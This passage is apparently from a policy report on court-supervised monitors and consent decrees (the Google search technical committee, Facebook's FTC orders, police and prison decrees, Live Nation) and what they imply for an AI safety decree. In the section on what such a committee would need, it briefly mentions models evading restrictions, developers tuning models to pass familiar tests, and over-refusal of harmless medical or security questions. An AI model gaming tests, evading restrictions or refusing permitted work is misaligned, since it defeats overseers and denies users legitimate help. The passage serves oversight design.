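No witness at the original trial testified that AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing described them as a central threat. Mehta found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they had previously looked for through search, and that Google might extend its dominance from search to AI. Google did not yet dominate AI. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 it had about 85 percent of the American market, while Google's Gemini had 7 percent.

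Google therefore may not do for Gemini what it had done for its search engine. It cannot, for example, refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that declines to install Gemini, or pay a phone maker to keep out a rival's AI product. The court could cover AI products, which were hardly an issue when the trial began, because it had not yet decided on the remedy. Changing a judgment afterwards is harder, and Sharma (2026) notes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that Mehta was already wondering in April 2026 whether this one would need fixing.

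The two sides disagreed about what counted as a generative AI product. The governments wanted to cover anything that used the technology, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google offered narrower terms, some limited to mobile apps. Mehta started from the governments' wording but added Google's condition that one of the product's main functions must be to answer requests for information on a wide range of topics.

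Because this definition depends on what a product does, Google cannot escape it by moving Gemini from a phone to a new device. It should remain useful longer than the categories in the AT&T decree, which engineers kept combining. But it would be a poor definition for a safety decree, because it would probably exclude a model that mainly writes software or one that a developer uses only in its own research, and either could be dangerous.

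### What rivals may obtain

A company must become a "qualified competitor" to receive search data or use Google's results. It has to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must also requalify every year. The governments called annual requalification "unnecessary red tape", but Mehta agreed with Google that an audit might reveal misuse of people's data only after the harm had occurred. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily, so the supervision of Google could benefit OpenAI, another frontier AI developer.

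A qualified competitor may obtain two kinds of data from Google at the marginal cost of supplying them. One is information about the web pages in Google's index, such as their addresses, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam. The other is data from users' searches that Google used to build two of its systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. Google need not hand over its algorithms, or language models it has refined after their initial training. A qualified competitor can also take out five-year licences to show Google's search results and advertisements. In the first year it may use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its American queries. The limit then falls, to push the competitor to develop its own technology.

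Mehta left many details open. After consulting the governments and the technical committee, he will decide how often Google must provide the user data, beyond a minimum of twice, and how quickly the 40 percent limit should fall. The governments will choose the safeguards for users' privacy with the committee's advice. This makes the judgment easier to adapt, much as Sabel and Simon recommended, but little of the data sharing can happen until the committee is working.

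### The committee's powers

The committee has five members, with expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. The Justice Department, the Colorado group and Google choose one each, and a majority of those three chooses the other two. The committee may, on reasonable notice, interview any Google employee, copy any document and inspect any system or building that employees can access. It may study Google's source code and algorithms once its members have signed a confidentiality agreement. It also investigates complaints from other companies. Google pays for all of this, and failing to pay promptly is a violation.

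These investigative powers are wide, but the committee cannot order Google to do anything. It reports to the governments every three months for the first three years and every six months after that, and must tell them immediately if it suspects a breach. The governments then decide whether to go to court. Mehta has called the committee an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department enforce the remedies, according to Courthouse News, and does not want to referee minor conflicts. The committee's reports are confidential, and its members may not speak publicly about their work.

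Even strong powers depend on the company's cooperation. Arnao and colleagues point to France, where the competition authority fined Google for breaking binding commitments, in part by failing to cooperate with a monitor. They also describe evasion through product design. After the European Commission required Google to offer Android users a choice of search engines, Google auctioned the places on the screen. The auction favoured the search engines that earned the most from each installation, not necessarily those that users would have preferred. A committee made up only of programmers could miss a problem like that, because recognising it requires an understanding of both the product and the business.

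### The committee's first year

Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, who is the chair, the Colorado group chose Gerry Campbell, and Google chose John Abowd, a professor.

The panel's members could not start work until everyone had agreed on their contracts. The governments wanted full-time members with salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time members on terms closer to those of expert witnesses, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026). It also proposed terms of one year instead of three, because it expected most of the work to come in the first year. The Microsoft case suggests otherwise, since the work there kept growing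 for years. Mehta pointed out that annual terms would mean negotiating pay again within months. All three members had signed by 30 March, almost four months after the judgment.

The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, shows how much of the early work was administrative. The committee's members had set up a legal entity, hired people to run its finances and staffing, and drawn up a budget. In early April they had asked Google for an interview with an employee who knew about data security, but a month later Google had not named one. Google had sent its first draft of the agreement on access to source code only on 14 April, and nobody had signed it. Five months after the judgment, the committee had a right to study Google's code but no agreed terms for doing so. The governments had rejected Google's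 first candidate for the internal compliance officer whom the judgment requires, and approved the second.

This account comes from Google's opponents, although it draws on information from Google's lawyers. Some of the delay was also predictable, since Mehta had allowed a year for setting up the committee when he chose a six-year term.

A harder dispute concerned information from other companies. The committee needs to hear from Google's rivals, who may have to reveal their plans or complain about a company they depend on. Google has a right to object to the committee's recommendations, but it cannot do that well without knowing what they rest on. In the Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 20 May, Google asked for its lawyers to see everything the committee had considered. It argued that anything less would deny it due process, because the recommendations could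 affect valuable property. The governments offered only the material that a recommendation relied on, and warned that some companies worried about Google even learning that they had contacted the committee.

Mehta mostly agreed with the governments. In his *Order* of 29 May (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he reasoned that automatic access might deter companies from speaking frankly, and that Google could still ask for more. He rejected the Colorado group's request to keep applicants' business plans from Google's lawyers entirely. Google may ask for a plan if it believes in good faith that it needs one to assess an application, and the judge will settle any disagreement.

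The ruling came four weeks after the parties first described the dispute to him, which is very fast compared with the AT&T waivers. A safety committee would face the same problem with employees who report dangerous practices and with outside researchers whose access a developer could cut off. Both groups would need at least this much protection. Because Mehta refused to include a ban on retaliation, the confidentiality rules are more important in Google's case.

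Disputes about the committee itself continued. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee, and predicted that the parties could resolve future disagreements "very quickly". The judgment protected members, but not their staff, from having to testify about their work. It also required Google to indemnify members, covering their losses if someone sued them over that work, and the staff wanted similar cover.

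According to the Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August, the parties had agreed to propose that staff be protected from having to testify, but had not yet agreed on indemnity. They had also agreed how to apply a rule barring members and staff from working for Google or its competitors for a year after leaving. They listed eleven companies as competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Anyone leaving for a competitor not on the list would give notice, and either side would have five business days to object.

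None of these questions is specific to Google, so a later decree could avoid many of the delays by copying the answers. Unlike Mehta, a government negotiating a consent decree can also refuse to settle until the company has signed the contracts for pay, indemnity and access to source code, while the company still wants the lawsuit to end.

### Where the Google cases stand in December 2026

The limits on Google's contracts have applied since February. The governments told Mehta in the spring that rivals would probably begin receiving data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Even on that schedule, access would begin about six years after the first complaint. Google has since objected that the governments are seeking measures beyond those Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

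Sharma, an economist whose research on the remedies had funding from one of Google's competitors, expects the contract limits to achieve little because Google can still pay to be the default. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed a deal worth billions of dollars to use Gemini in its voice assistant, Siri. Sharma is more hopeful about data sharing, if the data are recent and the licences are flexible. It is too early to test either prediction.

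Both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law, and argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The governments want the court to uphold that finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let the payments continue. Otherwise, the states argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins outright, the judgment loses its legal basis and the committee ends. This risk is much lower with a consent decree, because companies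 seldom appeal one.

Google will also have a monitor in its other federal monopoly case, which concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states had asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell its advertising exchange and the tool that publishers use to manage their advertising space (Montoya 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). In a ruling unsealed in September 2026, she refused and instead ordered changes in conduct, including closer integration between Google's products and those of its rivals (Department of Justice 2026). She also required an antitrust monitor (Hale 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). Federal enforcers have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not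 A Close Call'*). American judges seem more willing to supervise such companies than to divide them, which makes it important that the monitors work well.

### What an AI safety committee would need

Both committees were set up to help competitors. Microsoft's checks whether a rival's product can connect to Windows, and Google's checks whether a search company receives the data it is entitled to. A committee responsible for AI safety would need several things that Google's lacks.

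A committee supervising an AI developer would most need access to models before their release. Source code reveals fairly little about how a model will behave, because the behaviour depends mainly on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training it on examples. Nobody can read the weights as an engineer reads a program. The committee would have to run the model, try to make it do dangerous things and repeat the tests on a version without the usual safeguards. It would also need enough computing power for these tests. The Microsoft committee's tests of Windows Vista are a precedent for examining an unreleased product. Google's committee may inspect any system that employees can use, which might include an unreleased Gemini model, but only to check compliance with a judgment about search.

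Models that the developer uses only internally would need the same attention, because a rule about public releases would not cover them. The committee should therefore learn of a new model when employees start using it, or preferably during training.

Training records would help the committee interpret its findings. They would include where the training data came from, what behaviour the company rewarded, which safety tests it ran and what happened in any that went badly. Without them, a committee might see that a model had behaved well in a test but not that the company had trained it on very similar tests. As Microsoft's missing documentation illustrates, a right to inspect records is of little use if the company never kept them. The decree should therefore specify from its first day which records the developer must keep and for how long.

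The committee would also need a log of incidents, such as an employee's discovery that a model had evaded a restriction, a theft of weights or a customer's use of a model in a cyberattack. Google's committee can rely partly on complaints, because a competitor that receives poor data will notice and has a commercial reason to object, but people outside an AI company may never learn of a near miss. The developer would have to report serious incidents within a fixed number of hours or days, and the committee would need to check the log for omissions against internal messages and monitoring data. Someone would have to define "incident" carefully, because too broad a definition would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones, and too narrow a definition would let the company leave out whatever embarrasses it.

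Finding suitable people could be difficult. The Google judgment excludes anyone who has worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, and bars members from such work for a year after they serve. Similar rules for a frontier AI developer would temporarily exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. Dropping the rules would be worse, because it would make capture more likely. A decree could widen the choice by providing for good pay, as the governments wanted in Google's case, and for recruitment from universities and government laboratories. The committee would also have to protect what it saw. If it kept its own copies of a model's weights, it would become a target for thieves and foreign governments, so it should probably do most of its testing on the developer's premises.

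The confidentiality rules would need to change as well. Keeping Google's search data secret protects its business and its users, but a committee that discovers a dangerous model may need to warn other developers, a government security agency or the public. The decree could allow such warnings as long as they do not reveal how to exploit the danger. The decree should also let the committee go directly to the judge, in case the government that brought the suit does not want to act.

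Finally, the committee's findings would have to take effect quickly. A minor provision of the Google judgment offers a model. If Google believes that a rival has broken its advertising licence, it must warn the committee and the governments before it enforces its rights. If the governments object and go to court, Google must wait at least two weeks, and longer if the judge intervenes. Under a safety decree, a warning from the committee could similarly stop a release for two weeks, and the judge could extend the delay after hearing from the developer. A two-week delay would do the company some harm if the warning proved wrong, but far less than a delay of months, which is how long most of the disputes in these cases have taken.

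## Whether decrees change conduct: evidence from privacy orders, police and prisons

A technical committee can show a court what a company is doing, but a safety decree is worth having only if it makes the company behave better. The AT&T and music cases were mostly about markets and prices, so better evidence about conduct comes from the Federal Trade Commission's privacy order against Facebook and from federal supervision of police departments and state prisons. All of these cases carry a risk of paper compliance, in which an organisation writes the policies, holds the training and files the reports that an order requires but otherwise carries on much as before.

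### Facebook's first order

In 2012 the FTC charged Facebook with unfair or deceptive practices. Among other things, it alleged that Facebook had told users that apps would receive only the information they needed to work, when apps could get nearly all of users' information. Facebook accepted a 20-year consent order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme, which an outside assessor would review every two years.

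In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and about their friends, who had not consented. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have obtained information on as many as 87 million people. A newspaper reported the transfer in December 2015, but the public scandal began only in March 2018. In the meantime, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was safe.

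The assessor may have been right that the controls worked as Facebook described them. A review of this kind mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so a company can pass honestly even while an outside developer gives away user data that the developer has already collected.

### The 2019 penalty and the second order

In July 2019 the FTC announced a settlement in which Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year. The FTC alleged that the company had violated the 2012 order by failing to have reasonable privacy and security measures. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. It came with a new 20-year order that tried to make paper compliance harder:

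- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy.
- The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that it is complying.
- The company must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it.
- The assessor must gather facts and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what managers say.

The last change seems to have made a difference. In 2021 the new assessor found gaps and weaknesses in many parts of the programme, including its handling of outside companies and security incidents, according to the American Action Forum, a policy research group. Such findings are more useful to a regulator than a report of reasonable assurance during a major leak. But much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were.

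It is harder to show that Facebook's conduct improved. According to JD Supra, the FTC later alleged that some app developers kept receiving users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off any app that a person had not used for 90 days. This was much the same problem as in the original complaint eight years earlier. Facebook was also under an FTC order throughout the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company, now called Meta, to pay $25 billion for lies about its privacy practices, including some told after the scandal (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

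Facebook is a single company with no comparison group, so nobody can know whether it would have behaved worse without an order. But the order, regular outside reviews and the threat of a large penalty did not prevent a serious breach of the kind the order was meant to stop.

### The attempt to change the order

In May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to propose stricter terms for Meta. The company would be barred from profiting from data about users under 18. It would also be barred from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. The second term is close to what a safety decree would need, because it would make releases depend directly on an outsider's findings. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya doubted that the ban on profiting from minors' data was sufficiently related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC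 Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

The FTC relied on a statute that lets it change its own orders when facts or law have changed or "if the public interest shall so require" (the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*). Meta answered that only a court could change the 2020 order, which was unusual because the FTC had issued it but had also attached it to a court judgment. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the order. At a hearing before the FTC, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had agreed that the 2012 order could be changed later, but had not agreed to this for its replacement. The commissioners ruled that they could go ahead. In May 2025, the D.C. Circuit held that Kelly still had jurisdiction (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*).

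In April 2026 the government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceeding, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law let the FTC change its orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). In November a lawyer for Meta was still arguing that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports. Three and a half years after the FTC proposed the changes, the two sides still disagreed about who could make them. A decree over an AI developer could avoid this dispute with one clear sentence about who may modify it and how.

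### Why police departments are hard to compare

The evidence on police is better than the evidence on Facebook because there are thousands of police departments. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue departments with a pattern of misconduct. It investigates first, then may close the case, send a letter of advice or negotiate a settlement. PBS counted 67 investigations in about two decades. Twenty-four closed without a reform agreement, eight ended with promises that no outsider supervised, and nine were unresolved. The other 26 produced binding agreements overseen by monitors, more than half of them consent decrees.

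The Justice Department usually investigates a police department after a notorious use of force, which tends to happen when the department is doing unusually badly. Suppose a city's police kill six people in an average year. They kill ten in one year, the Justice Department investigates, and the next year the number returns to six. Comparing those two years would make the investigation appear to have cut killings by 40 percent, when the drop would have happened anyway. A before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit. If a department was getting steadily worse and a decree merely halted the decline, the comparison would show no improvement. Cities that agree to decrees may also have leaders who already wanted reform.

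All these objections apply to a count reported by The Marshall Project (2025). According to the database Mapping Police Violence, nearly three quarters of 18 departments with reform agreements had reduced their use of force, but the figure alone does not show how many would have done so without one. The more careful studies follow many departments over many years and compare changes in supervised departments with changes elsewhere. This method controls for permanent differences between cities and for national trends, but it does not fully correct for investigations that begin in an unusually bad year.

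### Lawsuits and killings

Powell, Meitl and Worrall examined civil rights suits in 23 jurisdictions that the Justice Department had targeted. They found modest evidence that such suits became less likely after federal intervention. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary adds that the benefit may not last. Comparing targeted departments with one another avoids equating troubled departments with ordinary ones, but it leaves open whether untargeted departments also improved. Lawsuits are also an indirect measure of police conduct. People may sue less because the police treat them better or because fewer lawyers take such cases, and publicity about a decree could encourage more people to sue.

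Goh (2020) studied killings by police, which are more serious and harder to hide. She followed more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, and the federal government had intervened in some way in 36 of them. Official counts of these deaths are unreliable, so she used Fatal Encounters, a database built from public records, news reports and volunteers' research.

| Type of intervention | Change in deaths |
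|---|---|
| Investigation | 27 percent fewer |
| Consent decree without a court-appointed monitor | No significant change |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29 percent fewer |
| Letter of advice that the department may ignore | 85 percent more |

The contrast between decrees with and without monitors fits the Facebook case, where a more independent assessor found problems that earlier reviews had missed. But only 36 departments experienced any intervention, and each row of the table covers fewer still. Courts also did not assign monitors at random, so the cities that got them may have differed in other ways. The 85 percent increase for letters of advice is a reason for caution about the whole table. Goh suggests that departments may regard a letter as a slap on the wrist, which could explain a failure to improve but hardly an increase that large. Chance or selection seems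 at least as likely an explanation.

### Crime and the cost of scrutiny

Critics of police decrees fear that officers will do less if they expect trouble for every mistake, and that crime will rise. The economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer tested this in 2020 by comparing crime in investigated cities with crime elsewhere. They attributed almost 900 additional homicides to investigations in five cities where a death had first caused a national outcry. Crime fell in cities where no such incident preceded the investigation. The difference suggests that public anger, or the police response to it, may have done more harm than federal oversight. These effects are very hard to separate because the outcry often prompted the investigation.

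In their first article, *De-Policing*, the law professor Stephen Rushin and the economist Griffin Edwards reported a rise in some crimes that was concentrated in the first years after federal intervention and then diminished. Their 2025 article, also titled *De-Policing*, used better methods and much more data, and found no evidence that police had pulled back. It also found that some years after intervention, crime had fallen in the targeted cities relative to the others.

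Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, studied the 2011 federal investigation of Seattle's police, which began without a great public outcry. The study used records of each stop to compare neighbourhoods within Seattle, and Seattle with other cities. Officers made 24 percent fewer stops on their own initiative. Serious crime did not detectably change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 or 3 percent. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55 percent of officer-initiated stops before the investigation but more than 90 percent of the reduction, so officers mostly gave up the stops over which they had the most discretion.

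Officers' arrest reports also grew by about 42 words, or 26 percent. Officers may have been thinking more carefully about each arrest, or only protecting themselves in writing. Campbell had no data on complaints against officers, so the study cannot show whether misconduct fell. It also examines an investigation that ended before Seattle had a decree, so it does not measure the effects of a decree.

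### Whether police reforms last

The criminologist Samuel Walker reviewed the research on federal police reform and found that evaluations of individual departments were generally favourable, but that some departments had slipped back. Nobody had studied the programme as a whole. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* found no appreciable effect on police conduct or public opinion in Chicago. It suggests that the city may have resisted reform, or may have made the useful changes before the decree began. PORAC, a California association of police officers, criticises decrees in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) for measuring procedures better than results. The association has an obvious interest in less supervision, but the gaps in the research give its criticism some support.

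In *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians*, Cox, Cunningham and Ortega (2024) examined cities facing lawsuits over discriminatory police hiring. They found that the threat of such a suit reduced police killings of non-white people in the long run, even though the suits were not about the use of force. The departments were also more diverse 25 years later. This suggests that a change in who works for an organisation can outlast a court's involvement more easily than a new manual can, though many other things also change in a city over 25 years.

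### Court orders over prisons

The best statistical evidence on what happens after supervision ends comes from prisons. In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform*, Boylan and Mocan studied twelve states whose entire prison systems came under federal court orders between 1970 and 1985. They list only two of the orders, in New Mexico and South Carolina, as consent decrees, so most of the evidence concerns judgments imposed on a state. They compared changes in the twelve states with changes in the rest of the country from 1951 to 2006, allowing for each state's long-term trend and for differences in income, unemployment and population.

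The orders raised prison spending. Four years before an order, a state typically spent about 72 percent as much per prisoner as other states, after adjusting for income. Two years after the order, it spent 102 percent as much. In the full analysis, operating costs per prisoner rose by about 27 percent and the imprisonment rate fell by 12 percent. Deaths in prison fell by 20 percent, or about six a year in an average state.

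The finding on deaths is much less secure than the finding on spending. It loses statistical significance when Boylan and Mocan look only at southern states, use another researcher's dates for the orders, or divide the years of supervision into five-year periods. Their main estimate also implies almost no reduction in deaths after 1980, when courts were issuing narrower orders.

Selection is a concern here too, since eight of the twelve states were in the South. Boylan and Mocan assume that judges were responding to long-standing bad conditions, not to a sudden decline. In their data, spending did not drop just before the orders, which supports this assumption and makes a simple return to normal an unlikely explanation for the increase.

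When courts released the states from supervision, spending did not fall back, and neither deaths nor prisoner numbers changed significantly. This is encouraging, but with only twelve states, the estimate for deaths is too imprecise to rule out a considerable rise. Boylan and Mocan also cite a report that Tennessee's prisons deteriorated after their release.

The improvements harmed people outside the prisons. States paid for the improvements by cutting cash welfare payments by about 22 percent rather than raising more revenue, and did not restore the payments after supervision ended. Boylan (2025), in *How Court Mitigation of Jail Overcrowding Affects Homicides*, found that orders against crowding in local jails between 1970 and 1988 reduced jail populations by 21 percent but increased homicides outside the jails by 15 percent. A judge who looks only at conditions inside a jail could count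 such an order as a success.

### Rare and severe hazards at a private company

All these studies depend on events that happen often enough to count. A decree over a frontier AI developer would mainly aim to prevent events that may never have happened before. If, for illustration, a decree halved a company's chance of causing a catastrophe each year from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 82 to 90 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, so a judge could learn very little from them about whether the decree had worked.

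The court would have to look at warning signs instead, such as the incident log and safety test results. Most of these records come from the company, which could improve its figures by reporting less or by preparing its models for familiar tests. The committee should therefore keep some of its own tests secret until it uses them. Goh's results, though uncertain, are another reason to require a monitor in any safety decree.

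Scrutiny could also make a developer cautious in the wrong places. Seattle's officers gave up discretionary stops, apparently without harm to public safety. But an AI company might refuse harmless questions about medicine or computer security, because refusing is easy and looks responsible, while doing little about a dangerous model that its own researchers use. A committee should record both the harmful requests that a model answers and the useful ones it wrongly refuses.

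A company may shift money between its activities, as states did in their budgets. If a decree requires expensive tests for cyberattacks, the developer might take staff from research on a danger the decree does not mention. The committee would need to see the whole safety budget to notice this.

Finally, the gains from a decree may fade sooner at an AI developer than in a prison or police force. A prison keeps its new buildings after court supervision ends, and a more diverse police force keeps many of its officers. A developer replaces its models every few months, and good safeguards on one model do not guarantee good safeguards on the next. Some improvements could last, such as secure computer systems and experienced safety staff. But the decree's testing duties would have to apply to every new model, and once the decree expired, the company could stop testing with the next release.

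## Capture, renegotiation and the ending of decrees

Control over a decree matters as much as its wording, because supervision can weaken long before the decree expires. The company can ask the judge to loosen the terms, or the government can stop enforcing them. Even if the text stays the same for decades, the officials responsible for it may change their minds, lose interest or come under pressure from the company.

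### How a court changes a decree over an objection

A judge has little reason to refuse a change to a decree that both sides want, as the appeals court told Judge Greene in the AT&T case. The law on contested changes comes mainly from three Supreme Court cases about meatpackers, a jail and a school district.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932) concerned the meatpacking decree that Epstein later criticised. In 1920 the government accused the five leading packers of dividing up the trade in livestock and meat. They agreed to a decree that ended their combination and barred each of them from dealing in 114 other foods, mainly fish, vegetables, fruit and groceries. Ten years later, two of them, Swift and Armour, argued that the food business had changed and asked to sell groceries again. A lower court let them sell groceries wholesale, and the government and two associations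 of wholesale grocers appealed.

In *United States v. Swift & Co*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a court can always modify an order that supervises future conduct, even if the defendant consented to it and the decree does not mention modification. But he made this power very hard to use by requiring the packers to make "a clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". They failed because the reasons for the ban still applied. Each packer could still add groceries to its refrigerated rail cars at little extra cost and undercut smaller rivals until they closed. In 1929 the packers' combined sales exceeded $2.5 billion, compared with $407 million for their thirteen main competitors. Justice Butler pointed out in dissent that the government had formally accepted that the packers now competed actively with each other.

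The packers failed again in 1960, and in 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court noted that their decree still stood as originally written. The government has had an easier time getting stricter terms. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1968), the justices let the government seek tougher relief against a monopolist because ten years of supervision had not restored competition. They added, as Goldfarb (1997) recounts in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, that a court should not relax a decree whose purposes "have not been fully achieved".

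The standard became more flexible with *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). People awaiting trial in Boston had sued over conditions in a jail dating from 1848. In 1979 local officials agreed to a decree for a new jail with 309 single cells, based on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and the court allowed a larger building. In 1989, during construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused, holding that the sheriff had not met the *Swift* standard.

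In *Rufo*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that *Swift* was too strict for decrees that reform public institutions, and set a two-step test. The party seeking a modification must first show a significant change in facts or law. This can mean that compliance has become much more burdensome, that unforeseen obstacles have made the decree unworkable, or that enforcing it would harm the public. Inconvenience is not enough. The modification must then be suitably tailored to the new circumstances, which means it should solve the problem they created without cutting the whole decree down to the constitutional minimum.

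*Horne v. Flores* (2009) went further. Students in Nogales, Arizona, had won a judgment that the state was failing to adequately fund teaching for children still learning English. Arizona missed deadlines to comply and incurred millions of dollars in contempt fines. The state's education superintendent and legislative leaders then asked for relief, although the governor did not. Lower courts refused because the state had still not provided the kind of funding they had ordered. The justices voted five to four to send the case back, and told the lower courts to consider whether Arizona now complied with federal law by other means, such as better teaching methods. The majority said a court should stop supervising officials once they have put a "durable remedy" in place. It also worried that officials sometimes welcome such orders and use them to bind their successors, which is close to Sandler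 and Schoenbrod's objection.

*Rufo* makes it possible to adjust a decree, and *Horne* requires a judge to consider whether the decree is still needed. Neither case involved a private company, so an AI developer could not rely on the concern for elected officials in *Horne*. The developer could still argue that it had found a durable remedy, for example because its latest model had passed every test. The judge would then have to decide whether good results from one model are enough evidence of how the next will perform.

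Under *Rufo*, a party that expected a change when it signed a decree faces a heavy burden if it later cites that change as a reason to modify the terms. Everyone who signs a decree over an AI developer will expect the technology to advance quickly, so a court might hold that rapid progress alone does not justify revising the decree. The decree should therefore state which developments would reopen it, such as a new kind of model or a better test, instead of leaving this to the general law.

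### Weak enforcement: Live Nation and Ticketmaster

The 2010 decree that barred Live Nation from retaliating against venues, for example by sending its concerts elsewhere, had a ten-year term. The venues were not parties to the decree and could not enforce it, so they depended on the Justice Department to act on their complaints.

In December 2019, about seven months before the decree was due to expire, the department accused Live Nation of repeatedly threatening venues and retaliating against some of them. It settled the dispute instead of seeking a contempt finding. Live Nation agreed to clearer terms, an independent monitor, a $1 million penalty for each future violation and an extension of the decree to the end of 2025. The court approved the new terms in January 2020.

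After the extension, the department sued in May 2024 to separate the two businesses, with the support of 39 states and the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In March 2026, a week into the trial, the department settled over the objections of some of its own antitrust officials, as Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026) reports. Under the terms described in Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026), Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, and the decree against retaliation would run for another eight years. The company would also give up 13 venues, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years and cap Ticketmaster's main service fees at 15 percent at its own amphitheatres.

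Most of the states refused to join the settlement and continued the trial. On 15 April the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally forced artists to use its promotion services if they wanted to perform in its large amphitheatres. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, and antitrust law automatically triples the damages. The states will ask for a break-up at a trial planned for February 2027. Live Nation has asked the judge to set the verdict aside and plans to appeal if that fails.

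The Justice Department argues that its settlement with Live Nation would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. This is reasonable, since appeals could delay a break-up into 2028. But in late November 2026, more than eight months after the deal, Judge Arun Subramanian had still not decided whether to approve it.

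Live Nation's rivals also doubt the terms. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports an estimate by AEG, which promotes concerts and sells tickets, that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 annual events at major venues. The ticket seller SeatGeek testified that it had offered venues "retaliation insurance" because they feared losing Live Nation's concerts if they switched. Both companies would profit from stricter terms, but SeatGeek would have had little reason to offer such insurance if venues had trusted the decree to protect them.

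The jury ruled on monopoly, not on whether Live Nation had obeyed the decree, and nobody can know how the company would have behaved without one. Still, the 2019 settlement is discouraging, because the government believed it had caught the company breaking the decree repeatedly, and the main consequence was a longer and somewhat stricter version of the same decree. An AI developer could reasonably decide that ignoring a safety rule was worth that consequence. A decree could deter violations better by listing more serious consequences in advance, such as an automatic pause on new releases after a second proven breach.

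### Influence on the government's side: Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

A company can also weaken supervision before it begins by influencing the officials who negotiate the terms. In the dispute over HPE's purchase of Juniper, the states' investigation produced an unusually full account of how this can happen, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California included in its order.

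HPE hired three well-connected advisers in January 2025, the month the government sued. One of them, Mike Davis, was a longtime friend of Gail Slater, who became head of the antitrust division. Davis had at first praised the lawsuit online. HPE offered to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years, but Slater objected to including such a promise in an antitrust settlement. Her deputy Roger Alford testified that, according to Slater, Davis told her, "If you don't approve this settlement, I will destroy you." At a meeting in June, Alford shook hands with everyone present and told each of them there were to be no more lobbyists. HPE took its case to Slater's superiors within days.

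The officials who resisted soon left. The department fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, in July 2025, citing insubordination. Slater resigned in February 2026. Alford said publicly that "cases are being resolved based on political connections, not the legal merits."

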